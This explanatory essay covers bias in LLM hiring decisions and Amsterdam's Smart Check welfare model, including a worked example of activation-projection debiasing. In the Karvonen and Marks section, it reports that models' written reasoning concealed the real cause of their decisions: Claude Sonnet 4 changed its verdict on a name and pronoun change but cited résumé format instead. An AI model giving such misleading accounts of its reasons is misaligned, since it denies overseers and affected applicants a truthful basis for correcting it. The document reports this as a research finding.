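
Language models' biases have changed much faster than employers'. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applications, identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names, and most favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most of the later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

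Gao and colleagues think the likely cause is post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model responds. If so, developers changed their models' bias in about a year, while decades of effort have hardly changed bias among employers. But developers often replaced one bias with its opposite. One exception was GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, which showed no measurable gap on race or sex.

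Post-training can also add a bias that nobody was looking for. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that post-trained models were better than their earlier versions at choosing applicants by skills and experience, but 3.6% less likely to hire older workers.

Passing a simple test of this kind doesn't show that a model will be fair in use, as the next study found.

### Bias that appears with realistic details

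Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with a test that models usually pass. They took 111 real résumés from IT workers, changed the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked each model whether to interview the person. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, one of which forbade favouring disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them. In this setting, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

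They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, the same models under the same instructions produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and white candidates grew from 2 points to 11. All the gaps favoured Black and female candidates.

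The researchers suspected that the gaps came from passages on Meta's careers page about hiring people from varied backgrounds, but deleting those passages left the gaps about the same. They also couldn't predict which combination of details would produce a gap. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for written reasoning first removed the gaps, but they came back when the researchers asked for highly selective hiring.

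The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for references to race or gender and had GPT-4o review it, and found none. They looked most closely at Claude Sonnet 4, in a setting where the model interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the name and pronouns changed the decision, but the model never mentioned race or gender as a reason.

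One of the 63 résumés belonged to an engineer with about 20 years of mostly military experience. When it carried a Black woman's name, the model recommended an interview because of that experience, though its explanation included a comment that the format could be better. The model rejected the same résumé under a white man's name, citing the format as part of the reason despite the experience. An employer who used these explanations to correct the model would have changed its policy on résumé formats instead of addressing the effect of the name.

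### Moving a model's internal numbers to the midpoint

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal calculations. As a language model reads text, each of its layers turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Earlier research had found that a concept such as sex often corresponds to a direction in this space of numbers, so that activations for men tend to lie further along it than activations for women. The repair removes differences along that direction. For race, it works like this:

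1. Run the model on short texts that signal a white or a Black person, and record the activations at each layer. Average them for each group.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's. After adjusting for how much each number normally varies, rescale the result to length 1. This is the race direction, u.
3. Measure how far along u each group's average lies. This distance is the average's projection onto u. The point halfway between the two projections is the target, b.
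4. When the model later reads a real résumé, move every activation along u until its projection equals b, and leave everything else about it unchanged.

In symbols, where v is an activation and v · u is its projection, step 4 is:

new v = v − (v · u − b) × u

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the average activation is (9, 12) for white names and (3, 4) for Black names, and that both numbers vary equally, so the adjustment in step 2 makes no difference. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (6, 8), which has length 10, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The projection of (9, 12) is 0.6 × 9 + 0.8 × 12 = 15, and that of (3, 4) is 5. The target b is therefore 10.

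| | Activation | Projection | Move along u | New activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, white names | (9, 12) | 15 | −5 | (6, 8) |
| Average, Black names | (3, 4) | 5 | +5 | (6, 8) |
| One résumé, white name | (10, 10) | 14 | −4 | (7.6, 6.8) |
| Same résumé, Black name | (4, 2) | 4 | +6 | (7.6, 6.8) |

After the move, the résumé has the same activation under either name, so the later steps of the calculation can't treat the two versions differently. It still differs from the average résumé at (6, 8), because the method changes only the part of the activation along the race direction. In a real model, names don't shift every activation by exactly the same amount, so some difference between the two versions remains.

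A simpler repair would set the projection to zero. In the example, this would move the white applicant's activation to (1.6, −1.2), far from either group's average. When the researchers tried it, some models still gave valid answers, but the Gemma-3 models did not.

### What the repair achieved and what it cost

Karvonen and Marks applied the repair for race and sex to four open models. The remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. When given no names, the models had used college affiliation as a proxy for race, favouring members of alumni groups from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over members of groups from Georgetown and Emory. The repair greatly reduced this gap too, although the researchers had found the race direction from artificial texts unrelated to these colleges.

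They checked for damage to the models by testing them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and counting how many applicants each one accepted. The acceptance rates reported here are from the realistic setting, where the models had shown bias.

| Model | Exam score before | Exam score after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
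| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss of general ability was small except in the smallest model. The changes in acceptance rates are more concerning. Karvonen and Marks attribute them mainly to the correction of bias, but that can hardly explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate. If two groups are the same size, closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group's rate would lift the average by only 6 points. The repair seems to have made the model more lenient in general. The researchers also had no data on job performance, so Raghavan's doubt about recommending the right people applies here as well.

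The method also needs access to a model's internal numbers, which an employer using a commercial model through a vendor doesn't have. The researchers could show that GPT-4o was biased, but only OpenAI could have repaired it this way. The method covers only the groups that someone thinks to include, and the study left out age and disability. It would probably do little for women whom a model rejects because of career breaks, because their disadvantage comes from the rule about breaks, not from the model's response to their sex.

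Even so, this is good evidence for Mullainathan's claim. Two researchers removed most of a large bias from four models without relying on any knowledge of how the models used race to reach a decision, and no training course for recruiters has reduced bias by nearly as much.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam failed even though it had more resources than most owners of a model. From 2019, the city developed Smart Check, a model to select which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers were making this selection by hand. Investigators could then demand bank statements or visit applicants at home, and in more than half of cases they found nothing wrong. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) says that the city mainly wanted to keep people from falling into debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess.

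The Dutch newspaper investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the fullest account, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the method and figures.

The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", an interpretable model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so people can see how each one affected a score. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and number of past addresses, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The city also consulted outside experts and a council that included welfare recipients, who told the city to stop.

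In 2022 the city tested the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. These are the results for the original model by citizenship:

| Applicants wrongly flagged, as a share of | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| those in the group who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| those in the group whom the model flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

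The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first two measures and against Dutch applicants by the third. The dispute over COMPAS involved the same conflict between measures. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model also placed nearly twice the burden on people with non-Western nationalities as on those with Western ones, and 14% more on men than on women.

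To correct the bias by nationality, the city gave some files in the training data more weight than others. Suppose that 50% of all files are labelled "worth investigating", but only 40% of those from Western nationals and 65% of those from non-Western nationals. In the standard version of this technique, each labelled file counts as 1.25 files if it is from a Western national (50/40) and 0.77 if it is from a non-Western national (50/65). Files without the label get weights of 0.83 and 1.43, respectively. The weighted share with the label is then 50% in both groups, so the model is less likely to treat signs of nationality as signs of error.

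In tests after the correction, the city's model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western nationals about equally often, and it seemed more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap between men and women remained, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications between June and August 2023. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed attention. It is unclear how well the model could be compared with caseworkers, because the Pulitzer Center says that a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced caseworkers.

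In a pilot of this size, a gap between men and women could arise by chance. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in six even if the model were fair. If the rates were 25% and 30.5%, a gap at least that wide would appear only about one time in 70. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another year of testing because the city couldn't "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 the official in charge stopped the pilot instead. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

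### What each correction needed

Amsterdam's model was the easiest of these to interpret, but that didn't help much. The city's staff could see how an applicant's assets affected a score, but they learned how many women the model wrongly flagged the following summer only by counting them. Measurement was also enough to find the fault in the health-care model, which the researchers then reduced by changing the label the model was trained to predict. Measurement also exposed the fault in the models that Karvonen and Marks tested, without relying on the models' written reasoning, which was misleading.

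After the pilot went wrong, though, the city needed an explanation. More than half of the files in the training data were labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks this helps to explain why the model flagged too many people, a problem that a higher cutoff could have corrected. It found the reversal of the biases harder to explain. The cause might have been the caseworkers' subjective labels, the reweighting or a change in who applied, and each would have needed a different remedy. Reading the model's formula can't show which cause was responsible, because all three concern the data or the applicants. Amazon's engineers, by contrast, had to look inside their model.

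Correcting a biased model depends on its owner wanting to know about the bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Better methods for explaining or repairing models would not have helped in either case. Without the regulation that Mullainathan called for, employers have some reason not to test for bias, because the results might end up in court.

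People's biases can go uncorrected for the same reason. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' errors only because it needed something to compare the model with. It found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. When the city dropped the model, it went back to those caseworkers. It has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
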